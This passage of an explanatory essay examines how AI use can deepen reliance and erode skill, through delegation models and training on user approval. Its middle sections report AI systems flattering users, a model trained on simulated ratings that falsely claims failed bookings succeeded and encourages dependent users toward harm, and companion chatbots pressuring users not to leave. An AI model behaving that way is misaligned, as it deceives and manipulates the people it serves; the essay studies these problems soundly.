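A numerical example shows the reversal. Suppose the researcher succeeds half the time alone and the AI succeeds 80% of the time. Success is worth 1 on a short project and 2 on a long one (after discounting for the delay), and α is 1.5. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.5 to him and the long one is worth 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5² = 0.625, so he does the long one. With AI available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. If he works alone, the short project is now worth 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.3² = 0.365 and the long one 1 − 1.5 × 0.8² = 0.04. So if he is patient enough to work alone, he switches to the short project. He switches because the gap is squared, which makes large temptations disproportionately hard to resist.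 If the penalty rose in proportion to the gap, AI would lower the value of both projects by the same amount and he would not switch.

Being encouraged to learn makes the researcher worse off. Suppose the long project is worth 4 and α is 3.7. Without AI, each period is worth about 1.08 to him if he stays unskilled and 1.00 if he becomes skilled. Skill is worth less because it would guarantee him a quick success on any short project, which he would find very hard to pass up for a long one, so he doesn't learn. AI creates a similar temptation, which lowers the most he can get while unskilled to 0.83. If he is patient, he now becomes skilled and gets 1.00, which is still less than the 1.08 he got without AI. Measuring only his skill would miss this loss and make the AI look beneficial.

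Blowing off and discouragement come closest to a reliance loop. The researcher uses AI because he is unskilled, and using it keeps him unskilled. This assumes that a skilled person outperforms the AI. Where the AI outperforms skilled people, he has much less reason to learn. Even where the assumption holds, his use of AI doesn't grow. He gives it the same kind of project every period, when he would otherwise have learned to do without it. Anyone who looks for loops by looking for rising use would therefore miss him.

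## Do the design and training of AI products deepen reliance?

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the researcher adapts to an AI that never changes, but companies keep adjusting real chatbots, partly in response to how people use them. For example, while a woman gets used to having a chatbot correct her emails, the company uses her ratings, return visits and subscription payments to help decide what the next version should be like.

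*Engagement optimisation* means designing or training a product to increase use, return visits or user approval. It could deepen reliance even if nobody at the company intends it to.

### How approval could train a chatbot to agree

Suppose a company collects thumbs-up ratings on its chatbot's replies, then adjusts the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. When users ask whether an email is good enough, half the replies are agreeable ("It's lovely, and I can write the next one for you") and half are candid ("It's fine, and you don't need me for these"). Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the agreeable replies and 50% of the candid ones.

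Suppose a company trains a model only to give replies that people like, and people approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 50% of candid ones. If the two kinds start out equally common and each becomes more common in proportion to its approval, the ratio of agreeable to candid replies grows by a factor of 1.2 in every round of training. Agreeable replies make up 71% of the total after five rounds and 86% after ten, although the company didn't set out to favor agreement.

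Users may change too. If, after five rounds, they are so used to agreement that they approve of only 40% of candid replies, the ratio of agreeable to candid replies starts growing by a factor of 1.5 a round, and the agreeable share reaches 95% after ten rounds in total.

A company can counteract this by also scoring replies on other qualities, such as accuracy. If those scores favour candid replies by a factor of 1.2, they cancel out the users' preference and the mix stays even. If the factor is only 1.1, agreeable replies reach 70% after ten rounds. Real training is far more complicated, but the example shows how a small preference can add up.

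Ratings can also favour dependence more directly, because the people who use a product most have the most chances to rate it. If ten heavy users each rate 20 replies a month and 90 light users each rate one, the heavy users supply 200 of the 290 ratings. People who have stopped using the chatbot supply none. If heavy users especially like offers to do the next task, training on these ratings will lead the chatbot to make more of those offers to everyone.

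This loop works across many users at once, so someone who never rates anything still gets a chatbot shaped by other people's ratings. An experiment will miss this loop if it keeps the model fixed, which is a sensible way to rule out improvements in the tool.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this kind of training can go wrong. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

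In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and they couldn't see whether the booking had gone through. The model learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whom the researchers had described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

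Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how many real people would. But the experiments show that a company can't rely on average ratings, because a chatbot could behave worst towards the people who already depend on it most while its overall ratings improve.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

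OpenAI trains its models on several *reward signals*, which are scores that make some replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is roughly what happens in the example above when the factor falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

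Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because user signals were positive. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. This made the A/B test a poor safeguard, because a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in a test based on approval.

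OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This case supports the idea that users' approval can make a model more agreeable, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the ratings contributed. It doesn't show that a more agreeable model makes people more reliant, because OpenAI did not report whether people used ChatGPT more while the update was live. The case also shows that a company can interrupt the loop, since OpenAI noticed the problem over a weekend. OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice a smaller change spread over several updates.

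### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery makes people want to use an AI again. They first showed that flattery is common. Across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be wrong in a personal conflict, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time.

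They then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Compared with people whose AI disapproved, those with the flattering AI were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated their likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

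But the disapproving AI may have put people off more than the flattering one attracted them. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral AI, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference in appeal between a flattering chatbot and an ordinary, balanced one is probably smaller. People also only said that they would return, and Yu's participants were poor at predicting how often they would use AI.

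In another of these experiments, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply. Flattery made people more willing to return whether they thought the adviser was a person or an AI, so its appeal isn't limited to chatbots. A loop could also form if people who don't apologise after a conflict lose friends and then confide in AI instead, but researchers can't test that with a single conversation.

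Ratings from real conversations support this. In one pattern that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially distorting people's actions, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, seemed to send its messages almost word for word, and immediately returned for the next one. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

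In separate data from users who sent feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but a thumbs-up given at the time can't reflect that regret.

The higher ratings may be due to the topic of the conversation rather than the risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software, and people may give higher ratings when they talk about their relationships than when they are trying to fix code.

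Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts the replies people will prefer so that a company can use its scores in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that carried more of these risks. This is more direct evidence about training, because such scores can shape a model long before any user rates it. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings would not simply be a mistake.

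### Wanting an AI more than liking it

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something (the pleasure it gives) from *wanting* it (the desire to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but with some addictions people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same separation in a trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

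The researchers altered the model with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that they added to or subtracted from its internal activity. Adding it made the model warm, so that it told jokes, expressed emotions and sought a relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the model, which differed in the strength of the vector and included the unaltered model.

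| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm AI compared with cold AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, over the month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

The warm AI lost some of its appeal over the month, while the cold one slowly gained some. Yet people who had talked to the warm AI ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship, although it had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. In a separate trial with only one conversation per person, the warm AI had no clear effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later.

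A company that tested these models with a single conversation would have overestimated the warm AI's lasting advantage almost threefold. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The evidence that people wanted the AI more is weaker than the word "wanting" suggests. The researchers set the schedule, so participants couldn't show a stronger wish for the AI by using it more often. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and it rose with the cold AI too. Kirk and colleagues also offered participants extra time to say goodbye, and 44% took it, but there was no clear overall difference between those with warm and cold versions. The study also compared the warm AI with a deliberately cold one, so it provides little evidence about how making an ordinary chatbot warmer would affect users.

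Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. That share is not surprisingly high. Their figures imply that wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so we would expect 28% to show both if the two changes were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm AI rather than a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when a warm AI was combined with emotional topics.

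Moderate warmth produced the greatest appeal and the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. Users' dislike of excessive warmth could stop a company from making its product too warm. But a company that tuned warmth for engagement would also arrive at roughly the amount that makes people most attached, even if it never measured attachment.

### Apps that ask people not to leave

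Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, use the cruder method of putting emotional pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used such pressure, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded, and some pretended to hold the user back physically. None of the replies did this on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation.

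De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Other kinds of pressure kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger seemed to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who replied to the pressure, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

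Staying an extra minute in one conversation doesn't show a reliance loop, and some of these tactics may reduce later use. The researchers showed each of another 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it begged the user to stay, and 46 when it gave a neutral reply. The average after the promise of one more thing was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply.

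A company that measured only how long conversations last would have reason to keep all of these tactics, but one that also measured whether people came back might drop the begging and keep the promise of one more thing.

It's hard to tell how much of this behaviour the companies intended. Flourish didn't do it, which shows that companies can avoid it. But on three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from people who enjoy writing or talking to a clingy character.

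### Memory, switching and acting unasked

A chatbot that remembers its user might be harder to give up. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected diaries and interviews from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. Their accounts suggest that personalised replies made the AI feel familiar, which helped build trust.

The randomised evidence is less supportive. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without memory. They also saw it as slightly more like a friend, but memory made little difference to most other outcomes. A month of short conversations may be too little for memory to matter much. Volpato and colleagues, by contrast, recruited people who already used AI for support at least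 weekly.

Memory could also keep people using a product they aren't attached to. Suppose a consultant has spent a year telling a chatbot about his clients. Explaining everything again to a better chatbot would take him ten hours, and this *switching cost* may keep him from moving. The switching cost alone doesn't make him delegate more, but if his only good notes on his clients are in the chatbot, working without any AI also becomes harder. The company also has less incentive to treat him well, because he is less likely to leave if it doesn't. Kirk's participants could not take their conversations to a rival chatbot, so the trial can't show how strong the effect of switching costs is. Letting people export what a chatbot knows about them would reduce the switching cost without removing the benefits of memory.

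AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, raise a different problem because a person's reliance on them can grow without any new decision to delegate. Someone using an ordinary chatbot makes that decision each time she types a request. If she gives an agent standing permission to handle her inbox, it can take on more kinds of email without her deciding again, and to work alone she has to step in and stop it. The drafts at Alibaba were an intermediate case, since they appeared without a prompt but human agents still had to send them.

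Her ratings may also become less informative, because she will find it hard to judge work she never watched, like the simulated users who couldn't see whether their booking had gone through. If the company trains the agent on her approval, it may reward the agent more for writing a reassuring summary than for handling her inbox well.

A company could randomly give some people an agent that acts without asking and others one that waits for permission. A month later, it could let everyone choose between the two settings and see whether the setting they started with had changed which one they wanted.

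### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expects people who benefit from ChatGPT to subscribe. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner, without making it for them.

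In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. Anthropic says it wants Claude to encourage only reliance that people would endorse on reflection.

There is a reasonable commercial case for these aims. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, but every message uses computing power that the company pays for, so it would rather have a satisfied customer who gets an answer quickly than a compulsive one who chats all night. People can also cancel, so a company that wants to keep customers for years may do better by being useful. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users over time despite long sessions. Kirk's results also fit this case, since the warm AI's advantage in appeal shrank over the month while people's judgments of how helpful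 it was stayed fairly stable.

Chalkidis and Søgaard are more pessimistic, and see no apparent economic incentive for developers to encourage people to disengage. That seems too strong for flat subscriptions, but more plausible for a product that makes money from advertising or from purchases during a conversation. The goodbye study is only weak evidence that advertising is to blame. An average of 43% of replies were manipulative in the three apps with adverts, compared with 29% in the two commercial apps without them. But Chai, which had adverts, had the lowest rate of the five.

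Return visits do not distinguish usefulness from dependence. One man may use a chatbot every week because it does his accounts well, and another because he has forgotten how to do them himself. Both count as returning users, and both may subscribe. Replacing thumbs-up ratings with return visits would reduce the reward for flattery that people soon tire of, but it could still reward a product for making people want it more without helping them more.

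A company would need other measures to tell the two men apart, such as how well people work when the chatbot is unavailable, or whether they are still glad a month later that they handed over a task. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. That is the right direction, but whether it helps depends on what the company measures.

Published values don't guarantee how a model will behave, either. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released the update that made its model flatter users. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Those commitments probably matter more than the wording of the values.

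### What outsiders can't check

Researchers outside a company can test how a chatbot behaves, as Cheng and De Freitas did by asking for advice or saying goodbye, but they usually can't see how much weight the company gives to ratings, return visits and subscriptions, or which versions it rejected and why.

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update is unusually detailed, but it doesn't include the numbers that would matter most here: the weight of the thumbs-up signal, the size of the A/B test, and any change in how often people used ChatGPT. In its later statement, OpenAI also doesn't explain how it knows whether people have done what they came for, since someone who leaves after two minutes may have found the answer or given up.

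Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven major model series from 2022 to 2025 and found that developers gave far less attention to deskilling and addiction than to dangers such as hate speech or cyberattacks. They found the same imbalance in research, with ten papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Their keyword search will have missed work that uses other terms, and a company may study dependence without publishing anything about it.

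Companies are also in the best position to test whether their products deepen reliance, because they can randomly assign versions to very large numbers of people. With users' consent, a company could give one group a more flattering chatbot and another a less flattering one for a month, then move everyone to the same version. If the first group used the chatbot more only while it was more flattering, they just preferred that version, but if they kept delegating more for weeks after the switch, the design had changed what they wanted or needed.

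## When does loss of skill make reliance hard to reverse?

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days, but a person can't restore a lost skill that quickly. A man who has a chatbot write all his letters can stop tomorrow if he still writes well. If he no longer does, or never did, stopping means sending worse letters for weeks or months, and he may sensibly decide to keep using the chatbot.

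His *unaided skill* is how well he performs without AI. Using AI could lower this skill or keep it from growing, and low skill is a reason to use AI more. But the main studies of unaided skill last between an hour and a few months, which is too short to show whether anyone gets stuck relying on AI for years. The claim that this happens rests mostly on mathematical models.

### One person and one AI

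Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and delegates some of them. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. She delegates a share p of her tasks to an AI with a fixed skill, a. Both θ and p change over time:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

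In the first equation, her skill grows through the tasks she does herself, and grows faster the more she has left to learn. It decays through the tasks she delegates, at a speed set by Δ. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures the errors in her own work and (1 − a)² the errors in the AI's. She delegates more when her errors are larger than the AI's and less when they are smaller, and κ sets how fast she adapts. The factors in front of the brackets slow each change near 0 and 1.

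In the paper's default case, the AI's skill is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. If her skill is also 0.5, she and the AI do equally well, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates. If she also delegates exactly a third of her tasks, practice and decay cancel out and her skill stays the same. But if her skill slips a little, the AI looks better, so she delegates more, practises less and loses more skill. If her skill rises a little, the reverse happens. In the long run she ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

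Now suppose she starts with a skill of 0.4, delegating 30% of her tasks. At first her skill rises by 0.043 per unit of time (the unit is arbitrary), but delegation rises faster, by 0.069. Her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she is delegating about 40% of her tasks, and then falls. The table shows how she and two other people with the same starting skill change over time.

| Time | Skill, never uses AI | Skill, always delegates 30% | Skill, adapts delegation | Share she delegates |
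|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.11 | over 99% |

The person who always delegates 30% settles at a skill of 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. He loses much of his skill from lack of practice, but he doesn't get trapped, and he ends up slightly better than the AI. The woman who adapts loses all her skill because she keeps adjusting how much she delegates in response to results. Each decision to delegate a bit more is reasonable by itself, since the AI is better than she is at that moment.

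Small differences at the start can therefore have large effects. With a skill of 0.4, the dividing line is at about 24% of tasks delegated. If she had begun by delegating 20%, she would have ended up fully skilled.

A short study could easily miss her decline. At time 2 her skill is higher than when she began, so a researcher who compared only these two skill levels would conclude that the AI was helping her learn. To see the problem, the researcher would have to compare her with someone who never used the AI, whose skill is already 0.63.

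A better AI widens the range of starting conditions that lead to a lasting loss of skill. A person with a skill of 0.7 who delegates 20% of her tasks will end up fully skilled if the AI's skill is 0.5, but with no skill if it is 0.8. People who overestimate the AI behave as if it were better than it is, so something like the speedup illusion could also lead them to lose their skill.

Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not to forecast anyone's skill. In the model, anyone who becomes better than the AI gradually stops using it altogether, which is wrong as a forecast because real experts delegate plenty of work they could do better themselves to save time. Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of errors could include time and effort. But then an AI could be "better" than a person while producing worse work, and people would tip into full delegation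 sooner than a comparison of quality would suggest.

### A population that gets stuck

People also decide whether to use AI by looking at how others are doing. In the model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person in a large population works either alone or with AI and tends to copy people who do better. Working alone raises a person's skill towards 1, and using AI lowers it towards a floor.

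What someone gains from working alone is proportional to skill. In the paper's main example, it is worth 1 to a fully skilled person and nothing to someone at the floor. What someone gains from AI is

AI benefit − crowding × share of people using AI.

Crowding occurs because AI tends to make people's work more alike. An advertising slogan written with AI may stand out if few others use AI, but sound like the rest if everyone does.

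When the AI benefit is 0.6 and the crowding strength is 0.25, a population can be stable with nobody using AI or with everybody using it. If nobody uses AI, everyone is fully skilled and gains 1 by working alone, which is more than the 0.6 they would gain by switching to AI. If everybody uses AI, each person gains 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, while working alone with no skill would bring nothing. To tell which situation a population will be in, we need to know its history as well as how good the AI is.

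This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. Frigerio and colleagues start with a population that hardly uses AI and slowly raise the AI benefit. Adoption stays low until the benefit passes about 0.925, then jumps. When they lower the benefit again, adoption stays high until the benefit drops to about 0.325, where people go back to working alone.

For this to happen at any level of benefit, the population has to meet the condition

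value of full skill × (1 − floor) − crowding > 8 × rate of random switching.

The left-hand side is the value of the skill that AI use destroys, minus the loss from crowding. The right-hand side accounts for people who change how they work for no particular reason. These changes make it harder for a population to stay stuck. In the example, the left-hand side is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, far above the right-hand side, which is 8 × 0.002 = 0.016.

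Hysteresis keeps people who work alone from adopting a moderately useful AI, and it also keeps AI users from going back to working alone. It becomes a ratchet only if the benefit of AI moves mostly in one direction, as it has in recent years. Because AI systems keep improving, a population is much more likely to reach the upper threshold than the lower one.

Crowding, where AI users' work loses value as it becomes more similar, works against the trap. If its strength is 1.2 instead of 0.25, and the AI benefit is 1.1, the population settles with half of its members using AI. If more people used it, some would do better working alone. This effect presumably matters a lot for slogans and short stories but very little for tax returns, which are just as useful when they are similar.

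The range from 0.325 to 0.925 also comes from a simplified version of the model, in which people who work alone have the average skill of the whole population. In reality they would be more skilled, because they are the ones practising. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately, and skills changed about as fast as people's choices, the range shrank to 0.79 to 0.96. When skills changed almost three times as fast as choices, the range disappeared. People who keep working alone stay good at it, so others can see that it is still worthwhile. But the population can then split into highly skilled people who work alone and AI users with almost no skill.

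In this fuller version, more varied AI output makes high adoption harder to reverse. Reducing the crowding strength from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly changes the upper threshold (0.96 to 0.95), but it lowers the bottom one from 0.79 to 0.65.

The fuller version of the model may make it look too easy to go back to working without AI, though. In the model, an AI user sees a skilled colleague doing well without AI and copies her, without considering that he lacks her skill. A real person would probably try one task on his own, see the result, and return to the AI. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if people compared AI with what they would achieve themselves.

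### Getting the skill back

Reliance can be hard to reverse because people can't relearn the skill, or because they have no reason to relearn it while the AI is there. Huang and Vishnoi's model is an example of the second case. The woman who adapted took about six units of time to fall from a skill of 0.40 to 0.11. Without the AI, she would climb back to 0.40 in about two. With the AI available, she never starts relearning, because anything she does alone is worse than what the AI would have produced. She would have to accept worse results for about three units of time before her own work matched the AI's.

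Park, Kim and Han (2026) make the stronger claim in *The enrichment paradox* that the skill itself is almost impossible to recover. Their model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's but adds that people delegate more when others do. The paradox is that improving the AI can make the people who use it much less capable. In their simulations, average human capability drops sharply once the AI reaches about 85% of the highest possible capability, from 0.59 when the AI is at 0.85 to 0.16 when it is at 0.90.

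They argue that the loss is irreversible because learning builds on existing skill, so someone with none learns extremely slowly. They estimate that recovery takes roughly 100/α, where α is the speed of learning, but this assumes learning stays as slow as it is at the very start. In their own equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and a person who stops delegating gets from zero to half of full capability in about 4.6/α, only a little over twice as long as from a starting point of 0.1. So the equation doesn't support the paper's statement that even complete removal of the AI cannot restore capability. People also tend to relearn things faster than they first learned them, as Hermann Ebbinghaus found when he studied his own memory in the 1880s, and neither model includes this.

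Park and colleagues set the model's speed of forgetting using data from four fields, including aviation and medicine. But they had only one figure for the decline in each field and chose the speed that reproduced it, so a good match was guaranteed, as they more or less concede. They also treat the finding that 38% of pilots failed a test as a 38% loss of capability, which is a strange conversion. The threshold of 0.85 is therefore best read as a feature of the simulation.

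### When the AI is better than any expert

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who practises long enough becomes perfect, while the AI never does. The long-run loss depends entirely on this assumption. The woman who ends up delegating everything produces work at the AI's level, 0.5, when she could have reached a perfect 1 with practice.

As an AI approaches perfection, its errors become tiny. On the model's scale, an AI with a skill of 0.95 makes errors a hundred times smaller than one with a skill of 0.5. Someone who started at 0.4 and never used AI would need about 29 times as long to catch up with the better AI as with the weaker one, and would do worse work than the AI until then. They might not see the benefit of working without AI within an ordinary career.

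Suppose instead that practice can raise people's skill only to 0.8, while the AI's is 0.9. The AI now always does better, so people delegate more and more until everyone delegates everything. There is no other stable state, so this loop can't be reversed. But an irreversible loop isn't necessarily harmful, because here the work is better than it would have been without delegation.

The rest of the argument then depends mainly on whether the AI will be available. If the woman can do nothing by herself, her work averages more than 0.8 only if the AI is available for at least 89% of her tasks (0.8/0.9). She could lose access because of an outage or because her employer bans it. Its price might also rise, and someone who can't do her job without a product is badly placed to refuse a higher price. The average is also a poor guide when a single failure could do serious harm, since a surgeon halfway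 through an operation can't wait for the service to come back as a copywriter can.

The argument also partly applies when the result depends on the user as well as the AI. Huang and Vishnoi consider a case where the quality of AI-assisted work is a weighted average of the two skills. With equal weights and an AI at 0.9, a person with a skill of 0.8 gets 0.85, and a person with no skill gets 0.45. If using AI erodes all her skill, the first person's result falls from 0.85 to 0.45, below the 0.8 she could originally get alone, even though the AI was always available and helped her at every step.

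This could be a serious problem if she loses her skill while using the AI. But if her judgment determines half of the quality, she presumably practices it each time she writes instructions or corrects a draft. She would be likely to lose skill only if checking AI work draws on a skill that people acquire by doing the work themselves. That may be true of programming or reading X-rays, but we can't assume it is true in general.

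The answer also differs between tasks. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI scored higher than people on closed, structured tasks but lower on open-ended ones. On that evidence, the long-run loss is a better reason to keep practising how to frame a research question than how to do long division. But which tasks AI does better will change as it improves, and people have to decide what to practise years before they know which tasks those will be.

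### What happens to unaided skill

Both models also assume that using AI leaves people less skilled than practice would have. The persistence experiments gave some evidence of this over about 15 minutes, and several other studies have looked at longer periods or more demanding material.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a field experiment in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. Park and colleagues report that students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. Students whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did not fall behind. Their results therefore can't show whether students who do fall behind will catch up, though Park and colleagues count them as evidence that people who keep practising recover.

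*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI users scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later test without it, a large gap, and they had not worked significantly faster. The lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI.

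These experiments show people failing to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had. The difference affects how hard reliance is to reverse. A student who never learned algebra has no earlier skill to recover, while an engineer who is out of practice may need only a week to recover theirs.

The best-known evidence of actual loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After 19 experienced doctors had worked with AI for 12 weeks, their rate of finding adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without it was about 21% lower, in relative terms, than before. This is worrying because these were experts and the period was short. But the study compared results before and after the AI arrived, without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also didn't measure how long the doctors would have needed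 to get their old rate back.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A random half could use any AI they liked, and about two-thirds of that half did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the new essays they wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant than the other group's.

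The first test had only five questions, and students with AI access broke the rules more often during it, although Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking explains at most a modest part of the gain. They also report that 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments show an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, so the result is not an outlier. Many of those experiments used AI that the researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average may overstate the gain from chatbots that people use on their own.

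The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that the AI took over different work in each study. In the mathematics classes, it could solve problems, which was the skill the exam tested. At Middlebury, students with AI access spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The test covered facts and concepts, so the part of the work they handed over mattered less for it. The students who mainly used AI to do the work for them wrote better essays while they had it, but the improvement was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is only suggestive.

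One version of Huang and Vishnoi's model allows for such learning, in which studying the AI's output pulls a person's skill towards the AI's. If this pull is as strong as the decay, someone who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up at 0.25 instead of zero. That would be an improvement for a beginner at 0.1 but a large loss for an expert. The trap still exists in this version, but it leaves people with more skill. A gain after one week, as at Middlebury, is consistent with this version, but also with students continuing to learn from AI for years.

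### Stuck in code they did not understand

These studies all concern the first link, from reliance to skill. The most vivid evidence for the return link, from low skill to more reliance, comes from students' own accounts. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) used surveys and four focus groups to study 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students spent a term designing and building a web application in teams, and the course encouraged them to use AI. Twenty of them had never done web development.

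Some students let the AI set up the project because they did not know how to start and the deadlines were close. They soon had a large program they could not follow. When it broke, they could not find the fault, so they asked the AI again. "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did," one student said. Another reported checking the AI's answers against another model, which gave similar ones. A third could not work out what was wrong, but a second model found the error at once.

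Unlike in the models, the students had not lost any skill. Their earlier delegation had produced something too complicated for the skill they had, so each use of AI made the next task harder to do alone. This loop could form within days, and it could trap competent people too, since an experienced engineer may struggle with 10,000 lines of code that she didn't write. But the loop is tied to the project, and a person can leave it behind by starting a new one.

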